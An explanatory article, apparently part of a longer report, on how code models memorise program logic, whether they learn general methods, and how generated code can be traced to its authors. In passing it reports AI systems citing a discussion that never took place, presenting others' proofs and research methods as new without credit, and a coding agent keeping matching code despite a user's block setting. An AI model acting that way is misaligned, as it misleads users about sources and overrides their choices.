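An audit of a large codebase can't spend several minutes on every function, so the researchers looked for a faster test. The best was a language model that read both functions and scored whether they had the same logic. On the CraneCode set, with the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the non-matching functions, it found 68% of the real matches, compared with 26–29% for measures of textual overlap. When real matches are rare, though, mistakes make up a larger share of the flagged functions. In 10,000 functions with about 197 real matches, the model would find 134 of them and flag about 98 others by mistake, so someone would still have to run the flagged code.

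### What the reference model matched by itself

The results would look much worse for OLMo without a reference model. Before it had trained on these functions, the 32-billion-parameter model already matched the behaviour of up to 6.3% of them (in C) and reproduced up to 4.3% nearly verbatim (in Rust). Some of these functions are simple enough that any good model would write them the same way. Others had probably appeared in the earlier training data.

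The C figures also suggest that the counts in the last column of the table are too high. The target model matched 8.1% of the C functions and the reference model 6.3%, a difference of 1.8 points. Yet for 3.4% of the functions, only the target model matched. The reference model must therefore have matched at least 1.6% that the target model did not. Training on a function shouldn't make a model worse at writing it, so most of these cases are probably due to chance. Two versions of a model may write the same function slightly differently, and sometimes only one version reproduces the original behaviour. Chance must also favour the target model about as often, and those functions are counted as memorised. A figure nearer 2% than 3.4% is therefore more believable for C. Counting the functions that only the reference model matched in each language would show how far to correct the other rows.

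### Many versions of the same logic

Repeated text makes verbatim copying more likely, as Yang and colleagues had found for CodeParrot. Meeus and colleagues checked whether repeated logic has a similar effect. For each function, they searched Dolmino for textual and semantic near-duplicates. A textual near-duplicate shares at least 40% of its five-token runs with the function. A semantic near-duplicate shares less text than that, but has a similarity score of at least 0.9 out of 1 from an embedding model, which assigns similar lists of numbers to code with similar meaning.

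These are the average counts for Python and OLMo-3-32B:

| What the target model wrote | Textual near-duplicates | Semantic near-duplicates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly the same text | 4.76 | 54.66 |
| The same behaviour in different text | 0.89 | 83.17 |
| Neither | 0.22 | 13.78 |

To separate the two effects, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each outcome from both counts at once. For Python, an increase of one standard deviation in the number of textual near-duplicates roughly doubled the odds of nearly verbatim output, while semantic near-duplicates made no clear difference. An increase of one standard deviation in semantic near-duplicates raised the odds of output with the same behaviour but different text by about 19%, while textual near-duplicates hardly affected them. The results were similar in the other four languages, where semantic near-duplicates raised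 those odds by 19% to 42%.

This fits how training works. If 80 files contain the same commission table in 80 different layouts, every file pushes the weights towards the same cities and rates, while the differences in layout mostly cancel out. The model therefore learns the table without learning a particular layout.

The link is weaker than it looks from the averages. The groups in the table depend only on what the target model wrote, so the middle row includes functions that the reference model could also write. Common tasks have many versions and are also easy, which must account for some of the association. The embedding model also measures shared logic only loosely. In another example, the reference model wrote a request to Baidu's translation service that matched the training function on none of the test inputs, yet the embedding model scored the pair at 0.98. Some of the 83 "versions"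 are probably functions that do a similar job by different rules. The number of semantic near-duplicates is also only a modest predictor on its own. Given one Python function from the middle row and one from outside it, the function from the middle row has more near-duplicates about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Whose commission table it was

The commission table in the main example is almost certainly a homework problem. *More Complex Conditions*, a chapter in the Java edition of a beginners' textbook from the Bulgarian programming school SoftUni, includes an exercise called "Trade Comissions" with the same three cities, sales limits and twelve rates. The filter had accepted the function as something an owner would want to keep confidential.

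Students publish their answers to such exercises. The GitHub user andreybozhkov posted a C# solution that puts the rates in a grid and uses loops to find the right row and column. It resembles neither the training function nor the target model's output, but its name repeats the textbook's misspelling of "commissions". Another student's repository, *Softuni*, collects solutions from several of the school's courses. One exercise can easily produce dozens of public programs that share a table of rates but little else, the kind of near-duplicates associated with functional memorisation.

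The student whose solution led to the training function wrote its text, but the model reproduced very little of it. The model did reproduce the rates, which come from the exercise, so if anyone deserves credit for them, it is the textbook's authors. A tool that traced the output to the training file would have wrongly named the student. Svetlin Nakov and a team of contributors released the C# edition, *Programming Basics with C#* (Nakov, 2019), under CC-BY-SA, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and requires adaptations to carry the same terms. Whether copyright protects a table of invented rates is a separate question.

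Other examples in the study have similar origins. The target model reproduced a speeding-ticket rule from a practice problem on the teaching site CodingBat, with limits of 60 and 80 and an allowance of 5 on the driver's birthday. A Rust function that searches for codes beginning with five zeros solves a puzzle from the 2016 edition of Advent of Code, a yearly programming contest. The filter's instructions listed Advent of Code as something to reject.

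Leaked logic can still have an owner. Logic that leaks in this way tends to have many versions in the corpus, which can arise in different ways. Hundreds of students may have answered the same exercise, so that the code has many authors but the rules have a single source. Hundreds of programmers may have followed the same convention, and there may be nobody to credit. Or one project may have many forks whose owners renamed and rearranged its code, so that every version goes back to A. Author. The number of near-duplicates is the same in all three cases, so telling them apart takes evidence about history, such as dates, shared mistakes or a surviving copyright line.

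The results are mildly reassuring for an author whose rules appear in only one public file. They suggest that a model is less likely to reproduce the logic, like the text, if nobody has copied it. But these results are averages, and a model could still reproduce a rule it saw once.

### How far to trust the rates

A perfect reference model would differ from the target model only in not having seen the function under test. The OLMo reference model had also missed midtraining, which made the model a better programmer. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the model solved 61 before midtraining and 84 after it. Some of the functions that only the target model could write are therefore probably ones that a better programmer could write without having seen them. The researchers acknowledge this and tried to limit the problem by leaving any description of the function's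 behaviour out of the prompt and by choosing functions whose details are hard to guess. That works well for a table of commission rates but less well for a function whose purpose is clear from its name.

The 80% threshold can err in both directions. A model that reproduces a pricing rule but rounds the result differently, or makes a small slip at the end, may fail every test. A model may also pass by luck when a function has only a few simple outcomes. Raising or lowering the threshold changes the rates, but the target model matched more functions than the reference model at every value the researchers tried.

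The rates also describe a selected sample. The 3.4% figure is a share of the C functions that passed the filter, which accepted fewer than one function in ten. The share of all code whose logic a model can reproduce could be higher, because simple functions are easier to reproduce, or lower, because they contain less to memorise. The filter also makes mistakes, and if many of the functions it accepted are exercises, the rates reflect popular homework more than business rules.

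Finally, some prompts, unlike the one for the commission function, gave the models more than the function's signature. In a StarCoder example, the preceding code encrypted and decrypted files, so a reader could guess that the next function, `get_key`, would turn a password into a key. The target model reproduced the training function's exact method, including its fixed "salt" (a value mixed in with the password) and its 100,000 rounds of scrambling. The reference model received the same hints and just returned the password, so hints alone do not explain the difference. But while an auditor who owns the code, or a programmer editing a copy of it, could supply a prompt from the original file, someone who asks an assistant for a shipping function in plain English supplies much less. The OLMo models in the study had also not been trained to act as assistants, and the effect of that training on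 memorised logic is unknown.

### Reducing the leakage

The usual removal of duplicate files before training does little about the 83 semantic near-duplicates, which by definition don't look alike. Meeus and colleagues recommend adding semantic deduplication, which compares embeddings and keeps only one or a few functions from each group of close matches. Their evidence is the association between versions and memorisation, and they did not train a model on deduplicated data to see whether its leakage fell. The right threshold is uncertain. If a score of 0.98 can group two functions with different rules, a strict filter would discard a lot of code that nobody has duplicated. Variety is also useful because seeing the same thing in many forms helps a model learn the general idea.

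Semantic deduplication could make leakage rarer without improving how programmers are credited. If a developer keeps only one of 80 versions of A. Author's function, that version may well be a fork without the copyright line.

The researchers also tried to remove memorised functions from a finished model. They took the 275 Python functions that only the OLMo-3-32B target model had reproduced, 65 as text and 210 as logic, and trained the model further to avoid them. Penalising the memorised versions alone could bring reproduction down to the reference model's level, but the model kept only about 75% of its score on a combined measure of usefulness. When they paired each memorised function with a preferred alternative, a valid function that another model had written with different logic, the model kept more than 90% of its score, and reproduction fell less but still substantially. However,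 one changed branch is enough to make a function fail the tests, so some of the apparent forgetting may leave most of the logic in place. The method also works only on memorised functions that someone has already found.

### Specific logic and general methods

The comparison is designed to exclude general skill. A function that both models can write, such as binary search, does not count, and the filter was supposed to reject textbook algorithms before the test began. The remaining material is mostly program logic.

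The comparison doesn't cleanly separate memorising a particular function from learning a common method. One of the Go examples is a rate limiter, which stops users from sending a server too many requests. The training function used a standard technique called a leaky bucket, in which a balance refills over time up to a fixed cap and each request uses up one unit. The target model reproduced this exactly, while the reference model got the central rule backwards and left out the cap. The researchers count this as functional memorisation, but the target model could equally have learned a well-known method during midtraining, probably from many people's implementations of it.

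This design gives no information about methods that the reference model already knew. For example, that model learned binary search from other people's code at an earlier stage, so the comparison treats the skill as a starting point. Measuring that skill requires a different kind of test, with problems that the training data does not already solve.

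## Whether models learn general methods

One way to test for general skill is to change a problem that a model may have seen so that the remembered solution is wrong. Suppose a programmer asks for A. Author's shipping function, except that parcels over 20 kilograms get 8.50 off instead of a surcharge. A model that had only memorised `shipping_cost` would probably add the 8.50 anyway, while one that had learned how to look up a rate and apply a condition could subtract it, even if no file in its training data did so.

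### Altered problems

Some studies change only the wording of a problem. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks covering tasks such as writing functions, fixing bugs and finding security flaws. They paraphrased the task descriptions or, where a task started from existing code, gave the variables random names. They made these changes stronger over five levels and measured a model's sensitivity as its largest drop in performance from one level to the next. They reasoned that even a small change should disrupt a memorised answer.

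Most models had a sensitivity below 0.4 when they wrote code from a description. The exception was StarCoder2, which reached about 0.8 on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. Memorisation is a likely reason, since StarCoder2's developers had included APPS in its training data. But they had also included CodeContests, a set of competition problems, and the researchers reported no similarly high sensitivity on that set.

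Low sensitivity to rewording is harder to interpret. Every model scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of real security flaws and their repairs. Many researchers suspect that models have trained on this collection, but Djiré and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models learned general patterns of vulnerability. They also offer another explanation, that a model may tolerate small changes to an example if its training data contained many copies of it. A model that gave the same wrong answer under every wording would also score near zero. The larger problem is that rewording leaves the correct solution unchanged, so a model that recognises the problem can still give the memorised answer.

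Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, changed the solution itself. For each of the 378 short Python tasks in MBPP+ and the 1,140 harder ones in BigCodeBench, they gave GPT-5 the task and its reference solution. GPT-5 altered one piece of the logic, for example by reversing a condition, then edited the description to match. Four programmers reviewed every pair and judged 91% of the altered MBPP+ tasks and 79% of the altered BigCodeBench tasks to be about as difficult as the originals. The rest were split almost evenly between harder and easier.

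The table shows the average drop in a model's success rate, as a percentage of its original rate. A model that fell from solving 40% of tasks to 30% would have a drop of 25%.

| Benchmark | Same task in new words | One piece of logic changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MBPP+ | 0.0% | 11.8% |
| BigCodeBench | 5.4% | 45.9% |

So a test that only rewords the tasks would have missed nearly all of the difficulty. The results also depend heavily on how hard the tasks are. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, solved 70% of the original MBPP+ tasks and did at least as well on the altered ones, which is hard to explain unless it had learned methods it could apply to new tasks. On the harder BigCodeBench tasks, its score fell from 42% on the originals to about 26% on the altered versions. Larger models generally adapted better, although the gains were less consistent on the harder tasks.

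Zhang and colleagues call the failures "harmful memorization" but stress that the term describes behaviour and doesn't establish that a model trained on the original task. An automatically altered program may do something nobody would normally want, and models could fail because they are worse at unusual requests. The researchers also measured how closely the answers to altered tasks resembled the original solutions, but this adds little because a correct answer to a task with one change should resemble the original anyway.

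Their experiment with further training is more informative. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on some of the BigCodeBench tasks and tested it on the others. Training it to imitate reference solutions raised its accuracy on the original versions of the test tasks from 25.9% to 27.6%, but it also raised their index of harmful memorisation, which multiplies resemblance to the old solution by the relative loss of accuracy, from 0.07 to 0.18. Rewarding it for code that passed tests raised accuracy to 26.8% and the index only to 0.08. Imitation therefore seems to make a model rely more on familiar solution patterns, even on tasks it was not trained on.

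Recent models still show signs of recall on larger tasks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build a working version of an existing public repository from a specification. It also measures what share of the 12-token sequences in an agent's code occur in the original. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models never did. All the models worked from the same specifications, so the specifications alone can't have forced that much overlap. High overlap did not guarantee a working program. On the remaining tasks, at least 156 for each of the three models, most of their code did not match the original at this length, though the measure would miss logic reproduced in different text.

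### Which documents an answer draws on

Influence analysis works backwards from an answer to the training data. The exact way to find out how much a document contributed would be to delete it, train the model again, and see how much less probable the answer became. Nobody can do that for millions of documents, so researchers estimate the result from the finished model:

1. They compute the gradient of the loss on the answer, a list that shows, for each weight, how a tiny change in that weight would change the loss.
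2. They compute the same kind of list for a training document.
3. They correct for the rest of the training data. Some weights matter to so much other text that further training would largely reverse a change to them, so a push on those weights counts for less.
4. They multiply the two lists weight by weight and add up the products.

In symbols, the influence of a document on an answer is

∇*L*(answer)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(document)

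where *L* is the loss, ∇*L* its gradient, and *H* the Hessian, a table of how the average training loss curves as the weights change. If a model had only two weights and step 3 changed nothing, an answer with gradient (2, 1) and a document with gradient (3, −1) would give 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A document with gradient (−1, 2) would give 0. A positive score means that training on the document makes the answer more probable. A score of 1 corresponds to an answer about 2.7 times as probable. For real models *H* is far too large to compute, and researchers use approximations.

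Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 that required a calculation, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. Ranking the whole training corpus for one question would take about as much computing as training the model, so they ranked a sample of 5 million documents.

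The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For calculations, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The researchers found lower-ranked documents containing steps of the answer for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the low figures weren't because the sample lacked the answers.

The influential documents for calculations mostly showed how to do similar calculations. For the slope questions, 7 documents in the top 100 lists contained code for the calculation, including a JavaScript function that works out the equation of a line from two points, and 13 gave the formula. Documents with the code or the formula reached the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. In most of the calculation tasks, a document that helped with one question also tended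 to help with others of the same type. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next.

Code mattered even though the questions were about mathematics. Material from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, was about ten times as common among the most influential documents as in the sample overall, and other code sources were about twice as common. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) found a similar effect in a model fine-tuned on mathematics and code. The most helpful examples for each subject came mainly from that subject, but examples from the other also helped. An author's public code may thus help a model with tasks unrelated to the author's project.

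Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models they studied might instead depend on rare documents containing the exact worked answers, which their sample could easily have missed. They think this is unlikely for subtraction and multiplication of small numbers, and the relevance of the documents they did find supports their view. But the calculations were simple, and they did not study programming tasks. It is still an open question whether a model writes a rate limiter from a few memorised implementations or from a broad knowledge of servers.

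If the finding carries over to code, naming a single author for a general method would be arbitrary. The slope formula is taught in school, none of the 20 documents is its origin, and a model could probably have learned it without any one of them. Program logic may be more like a fact with a particular source, since nobody can work out Sofia's commission rates from a general procedure.

Credit could be divided among authors by influence score if the scores are accurate enough. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the scores' accuracy in *Under the Influence*. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. Where only the model trained with those sentences had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether influence analysis of that model would rank the sentences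 highest.

On average it favoured them, but the rankings for individual questions were much less reliable. Among the ten top-ranked sentences for a grammatical pattern, the share that contained the pattern ranged from 30% for reflexives such as "himself" to 86% in the best case. A plain keyword search found the reflexives every time. For facts learned from Wikipedia, such as Paris being the capital of France, only 19% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both the city and the country, and 66% mentioned just one.

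Some of these apparent misses may be real influences. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The models were also very small by current standards, and earlier work suggests that influence analysis picks up more abstract connections in larger ones. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that payments based on such scores could be unfair, and their results support the warning. An author whose file contained the exact method might be paid less than one whose file happened to share a few words with the answer.

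### Methods without an author

A network can also learn a method that none of its training data describes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small networks that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The training data consisted of sums and their answers, so a network could have stored them as a table instead of learning a method.

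The researchers examined the weights and disabled parts of the calculation, and worked out that the networks treated each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The networks added the angles using sines, cosines and trigonometric identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

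During training, the networks first memorised the training sums, then gradually developed the trigonometric method, and finally lost the memorised answers. The last phase explains grokking, in which a network that has long been perfect on its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. The last phase also shows that a network can hold memorised answers and a general method at the same time, so evidence of one doesn't rule out the other. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) found that the same circular representation emerges reliably in an even simpler network that starts from random weights.

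Mathematicians already knew this trigonometry, but the networks did not learn it from anyone's text. A code model might have developed some of its skills in a similar way. Those skills would still depend on the training data, but no author in it would have written the method down. However, a network that learns one kind of sum is very different from a model trained on millions of repositories, and those repositories do contain descriptions of most common methods.

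Researchers have since looked for comparable procedures in general-purpose language models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that such models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that rises as the numbers grow and repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. In the cycle of ten, 7 and 17 sit at the same angle, which is useful for working out last digits. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a "bag of heuristics" in which individual neurons each favour answers with some simple property, such as falling within a certain range. The two accounts could describe different parts of the same calculation. Neither resembles looking up a memorised sum, but a collection of rules of thumb falls well short of the single exact procedure that Nanda and colleagues found.

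### New algorithms and proofs

The clearest evidence that models can go beyond reproduction is results that nobody had before. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, has language models propose changes to a program, scores each version automatically, and builds on the best ones. In 2025 it found a faster way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. Volker Strassen showed in 1969 how to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying his method twice multiplies 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) recounts that this record stood for general number systems until AlphaEvolve improved on it. Other researchers soon built on its results, and *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gives a version that doesn't need complex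 numbers.

AlphaEvolve could not have copied its 48-multiplication algorithm, because no such algorithm existed before. But its search can also succeed without finding a general method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem on which the researchers scored AlphaEvolve's programs only for perfect squares. Some programs generated the correct solution directly, while others found, by chance, solutions that worked but didn't capture the underlying principle.

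AI systems have also found new proofs. In January 2026, Harmonic's system Aristotle solved problem 728 on a public list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. A forum participant known as KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems AI had supposedly solved first, searched the literature and found none for this one. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) calls it the first Erdős problem recognised as solved by an AI system on its own, but notes that nobody can rule out an earlier solution. AI systems then solved harder problems. Later in 2026, one of OpenAI's internal general-purpose models found a counterexample to Erdős's planar unit-distance conjecture, and a shorter version that people have checked is also available, according to *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026).

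These cases show that models can do more than reproduce what they have seen, but they don't show where an ordinary answer comes from. A model that can disprove a conjecture may still use a textbook's commission rates when asked to write a sales function.

### Old ideas presented as new

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports. Bloom marked a problem "open" on his site when he knew of no published solution. Weil deleted the post.

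In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain that they used the model to search the literature and that it returned the papers. The solution to one problem was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 article, which relied on earlier work in German. Another solution followed from a more general theorem in a paper that mentioned neither Erdős nor his question. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had passed off answers from the internet as its own. GPT-5 had named the sources correctly, but the announcement did not credit them.

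A second case in the same report is more troubling for authors. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 how many checks an error-correcting code needs if it must exclude every pattern that represents a fully connected group of points in a network. GPT-5 first gave faulty arguments and cited an online discussion that never took place. When they challenged it, it proved that the code needs at least half as many checks as the network has points. They found a matching construction themselves and believed that they had settled the question. Then they learned that Noga Alon had published the same bound, with the same proof, nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 Pro cited Alon's paper when asked in a fresh session whether it knew anything about the question.

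Guruswami and Gopalan concluded that GPT-5 had reproduced Alon's proof without recognising its source. That is plausible, but they could not rule out that it had derived the proof independently, because the argument rests on a classical theorem that a skilled mathematician might try. Telling the two apart would require testing a model trained without Alon's paper, like the reference models used to detect functional memorisation. In either case, GPT-5's answer credited nobody, and two experts nearly claimed someone else's result as their own.

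Such overlaps are common. GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős problems in January 2026, but one of them, number 397, had been a question on China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). A public wiki tracks AI work on the Erdős problems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the contributions it listed up to 30 June 2026 that AI had made largely on its own. About 60 had no known comparable published result, and people later found one for about 25 others, roughly three in ten of the total. That share will grow if more old papers come to light. People overlook earlier work too. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's list changed from open to solved, and Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some had been solved years before.

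*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) measured how often AI-written research presents existing ideas as its own. Thirteen experts in language technology examined 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems. They were told to assume plagiarism and look for the source, then to score each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one copy of an existing method). A score of 4 meant that the document had taken a significant part of its method from two or three earlier works without credit. Twelve documents, or 24%, scored 4 or 5 and kept that score after the earlier works' authors had checked the comparison. The share was 36% when cases in which those authors did not reply were included.

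One proposal, showcased in an earlier study as an example of AI-generated research, followed a published paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty step by step but renamed its parts. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" became a "resonance graph". The relation between `parcel_fee` and `shipping_cost` is similar, except that here the copied material was a research method. Academic convention requires credit for a method, though no software licence would.

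The 24% is hard to interpret because the experts did not also examine proposals written by people under the same instructions. People who expect plagiarism may also find more of it, although checking with the original authors reduces that risk. Most of the documents came from a system that first retrieved published papers on the topic and gave them to the model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the copied ideas may therefore have come from those papers rather than from the model's training. In those cases, the missing credit is easier to fix than in an answer drawn from a model's weights, because the system could have recorded every paper it used.

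The copied proposals had passed the system's plagiarism check. To see why, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers as new proposals and tested several ways of detecting the copying. Given a proposal together with its source, a language model recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When it had to find the source through an academic search engine, the rate fell to 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 68% for GPT-4o. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, caught none of the 36 proposals they submitted.

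## Tracing generated code back to its authors

Before anyone can credit the author of a piece of generated code, they have to find its source. Gupta and Pruthi's experiment with research ideas showed that this is harder than recognising a copy with the source at hand. For code, the search may cover billions of files. Even if it finds the source file, the name and licence attached may be wrong.

### How fingerprint matching works

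Winnowing finds copied passages by reducing each file to a small set of numbers, called fingerprints, and comparing those instead of the full files. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken introduced it in *Winnowing* (2003) and used it in MOSS, a service many universities use to catch copied programming homework.

Take one line of A. Author's function, `cost = rates[zone] * weight_kg`. The software processes it as follows:

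1. It removes whatever a copier could easily change. It deletes spaces and comments and replaces each name the programmer chose with the same letter. This leaves eight tokens: `V = V [ V ] * V`.
2. It lists every overlapping run of *k* tokens. With *k* = 3 there are six runs, starting with `V = V` and `= V [`.
3. It converts each run to a number with a hash function, which always gives the same number for the same input and almost never gives the same number for two different inputs. Suppose the six hashes are 52, 17, 88, 34, 61 and 25.
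4. It slides a window of *w* hashes along the list and keeps the smallest hash in each position. With *w* = 3 the windows are (52, 17, 88), (17, 88, 34), (88, 34, 61) and (34, 61, 25), and the smallest hashes are 17, 17, 34 and 25. The fingerprints are therefore {17, 34, 25}.
5. It compares this set with another file's set, usually by dividing the number of fingerprints they share by the number of different fingerprints in the two sets combined.

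A copy with new names, `total = prices[area] * kg`, becomes the same eight tokens as the original line and scores 1. The matching calculation in `parcel_fee`, `price * kilos + extra`, becomes `V * V + V`. None of its three runs occurs in the original line, so it scores 0.

Winnowing always detects a shared stretch of at least *w* + *k* − 1 tokens, which is five in this example. Five tokens contain three overlapping runs of *k* tokens, enough to fill one window. That window holds the same three hashes in both files, so its smallest hash is also the same, whatever code surrounds it. Stretches shorter than *k* tokens never match, and those in between match only sometimes.

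Simpler ways of choosing fingerprints don't give this guarantee. If the software kept every tenth hash, one extra token at the top of a file would shift all the later positions. Keeping only the hashes divisible by 50 would avoid that problem but leave some passages without fingerprints. In a test on 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of almost 30,000 characters without any. Winnowing kept about the same share of the hashes in that test, 2%, without leaving such gaps.

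The rewriting changed nearly everything that winnowing compares, so the complete shipping functions have only a little in common. After the first step, both begin with `def V(V, V):`, but so does every Python function with two plain parameters. MOSS reduces such matches by ignoring the most common hashes. The other matches are scraps such as `if V > 20`, which is shorter than the guaranteed length and could appear in unrelated code.

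### Searching a whole training corpus

A code model's training set can contain billions of files, far more than the few hundred assignments a teacher compares, so search tools build an index in advance. *FindMyText* (2026), which checks whether a passage occurs in a large web corpus, stores a list of the documents and positions where each fingerprint appears, and can split the indexing across many machines.

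Gurioli and colleagues found that the search time of a MOSS-style system still grew almost in proportion to the number of files. Their system, HybridSourceTracker, has two stages. A neural network with 300 million weights first converts a code fragment into a list of 1,024 numbers, and a database returns the 100 stored snippets whose lists are most similar. Winnowing then ranks those 100. The first stage scales well because each tenfold increase in the collection adds only a roughly fixed amount of time to a search.

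The researchers trained and tested the system on 10 million snippets from The Stack v2. For the main test, they cut fragments out of known snippets, replaced some repeated names with random strings in half the cases, and searched for the originals among up to 100,000 snippets. A search scored 1 if the right source came first, ½ if it came second, and so on, and 0 if it was missing. The table gives the average scores for the largest collection as percentages.

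| Fragment length | Typical number of lines | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker | OLMoTrace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 20.4 | 10.5 | 26.1 |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 68.3 | 68.9 | 39.2 |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 84.2 | 89.6 | 44.3 |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 91.3 | 95.4 | 53.4 |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 67.3 |

OLMoTrace searches the training data of the open OLMo models for the longest exact matches with a model's output. It can search 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds on average. The test of OLMoTrace used renamed fragments, so the comparison with the other two columns is rough. Its scores are low because every changed name breaks an exact match into shorter pieces, which many unrelated files also contain. It should do much better on unaltered copies.

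HybridSourceTracker's scores for longer fragments are impressive, but the test was easier than real use. The fragments came from the collection, not from a language model, so every search had a right answer. Generated code may have no single source, and the system would still return a ranked list. The collection was also tiny compared with a full training set, where a popular function may have hundreds of near-identical copies and the top result could be any of them.

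When the system missed the right source, the researchers had a language model rate how closely the suggested source resembled the fragment, from 1 (independent) to 5 (clearly derived). The average rating rose from about 1.4 for the shortest fragments to 2.6 for the longest. The researchers consider such suggestions useful to programmers who want to see related code. That seems right, but an average of 2.6 is weak grounds for crediting someone in a file.

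All these tools need the training data. Outsiders can search The Stack v2, which StarCoder2 trained on, but most commercial developers don't publish their training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but as Gurioli and colleagues point out, nobody can search a summary for a function.

### Searching the web instead

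*CodeGenLink* (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on for Copilot that doesn't need the training data. After Copilot writes code, a language model with web search looks for pages with similar code. The tool extracts the code from those pages, discards pages whose code isn't similar enough, and looks for a licence on the rest.

The researchers tested the tool on 201 Java and Python tasks, and two of the researchers checked the links by hand. When a clone detector filtered the links, between 88% and 100% of those kept were relevant, depending on the threshold. With a simpler filter that compared the words in the code, as few as 58% were relevant on one set of tasks.

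Most of the generated code had no close match, however. In 100 tasks from the CoderEval benchmark, the search returned 263 links, and the researchers rated 14 of them, for 11 pieces of code, as highly relevant. In the other 101 tasks, 26 pieces of code had a highly relevant link, but the researchers had chosen those tasks because an earlier study had found a relevant link for each. They couldn't measure how many true sources the search missed, because nobody knows the full list. Some of the unmatched code probably had no particular source, and some may have come from repositories that the search engine didn't return.

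A similar page on the web is also weaker evidence of where generated code came from than a similar file in the training data, because the page may be newer than the model, or a model may have written the code on it. Bifolco and colleagues list detecting AI-written pages as future work.

Asking an assistant for its sources is less reliable. Gurioli and colleagues report that, in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, up to 48% of the links Google's Gemini gave for its code were unrelated to that code.

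### What Copilot shows its users

In June 2022, Copilot gained a filter that could block suggestions of 150 or more characters, ignoring spaces, that matched public code (GitHub, *Preview*, 2022). A. Author's function has 152 characters, not counting spaces or the copyright line, so a complete copy would have been just long enough to block. If the programmer had typed the first line and Copilot had supplied the rest, the suggestion would have had only 119 characters, too few for the filter to block.

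The current version checks each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in all, against an index of every public repository on GitHub. Users can block matches or allow them. If they allow them, Copilot lists the matching files and any licence it found, and the user decides whether to add a credit or remove the code. In most code editors, the list for an accepted suggestion goes into a log. Copilot doesn't add a credit to the code itself, so a user who never opens the log will publish the code without one.

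The check doesn't cover code outside GitHub, and its index is refreshed only every few months. If a user edits a suggestion, Copilot does not check the edited version. GitHub allows the check only 10 to 20 milliseconds, which probably explains why it looks for close textual matches and not for similar logic.

Coding agents, which write and change whole files with little supervision, have weaker protection. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the agent keeps matching code and records a link in its session log, even if the user has chosen to block matches. Users are least likely to notice a reference here because an agent produces much more code than a programmer can read line by line.

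Even a correct match may not identify an author. GitHub suggests that users test the feature by having Copilot write FizzBuzz, a beginners' exercise in which a program counts upwards and replaces some numbers with words. The sample log lists two matching repositories, one under the GPL and one for which Copilot found no licence. Neither repository's owner invented the exercise, and it would be absurd to put a product under the GPL because it contains FizzBuzz. Yet the match appears in the log just as a copy of `shipping_cost` would.

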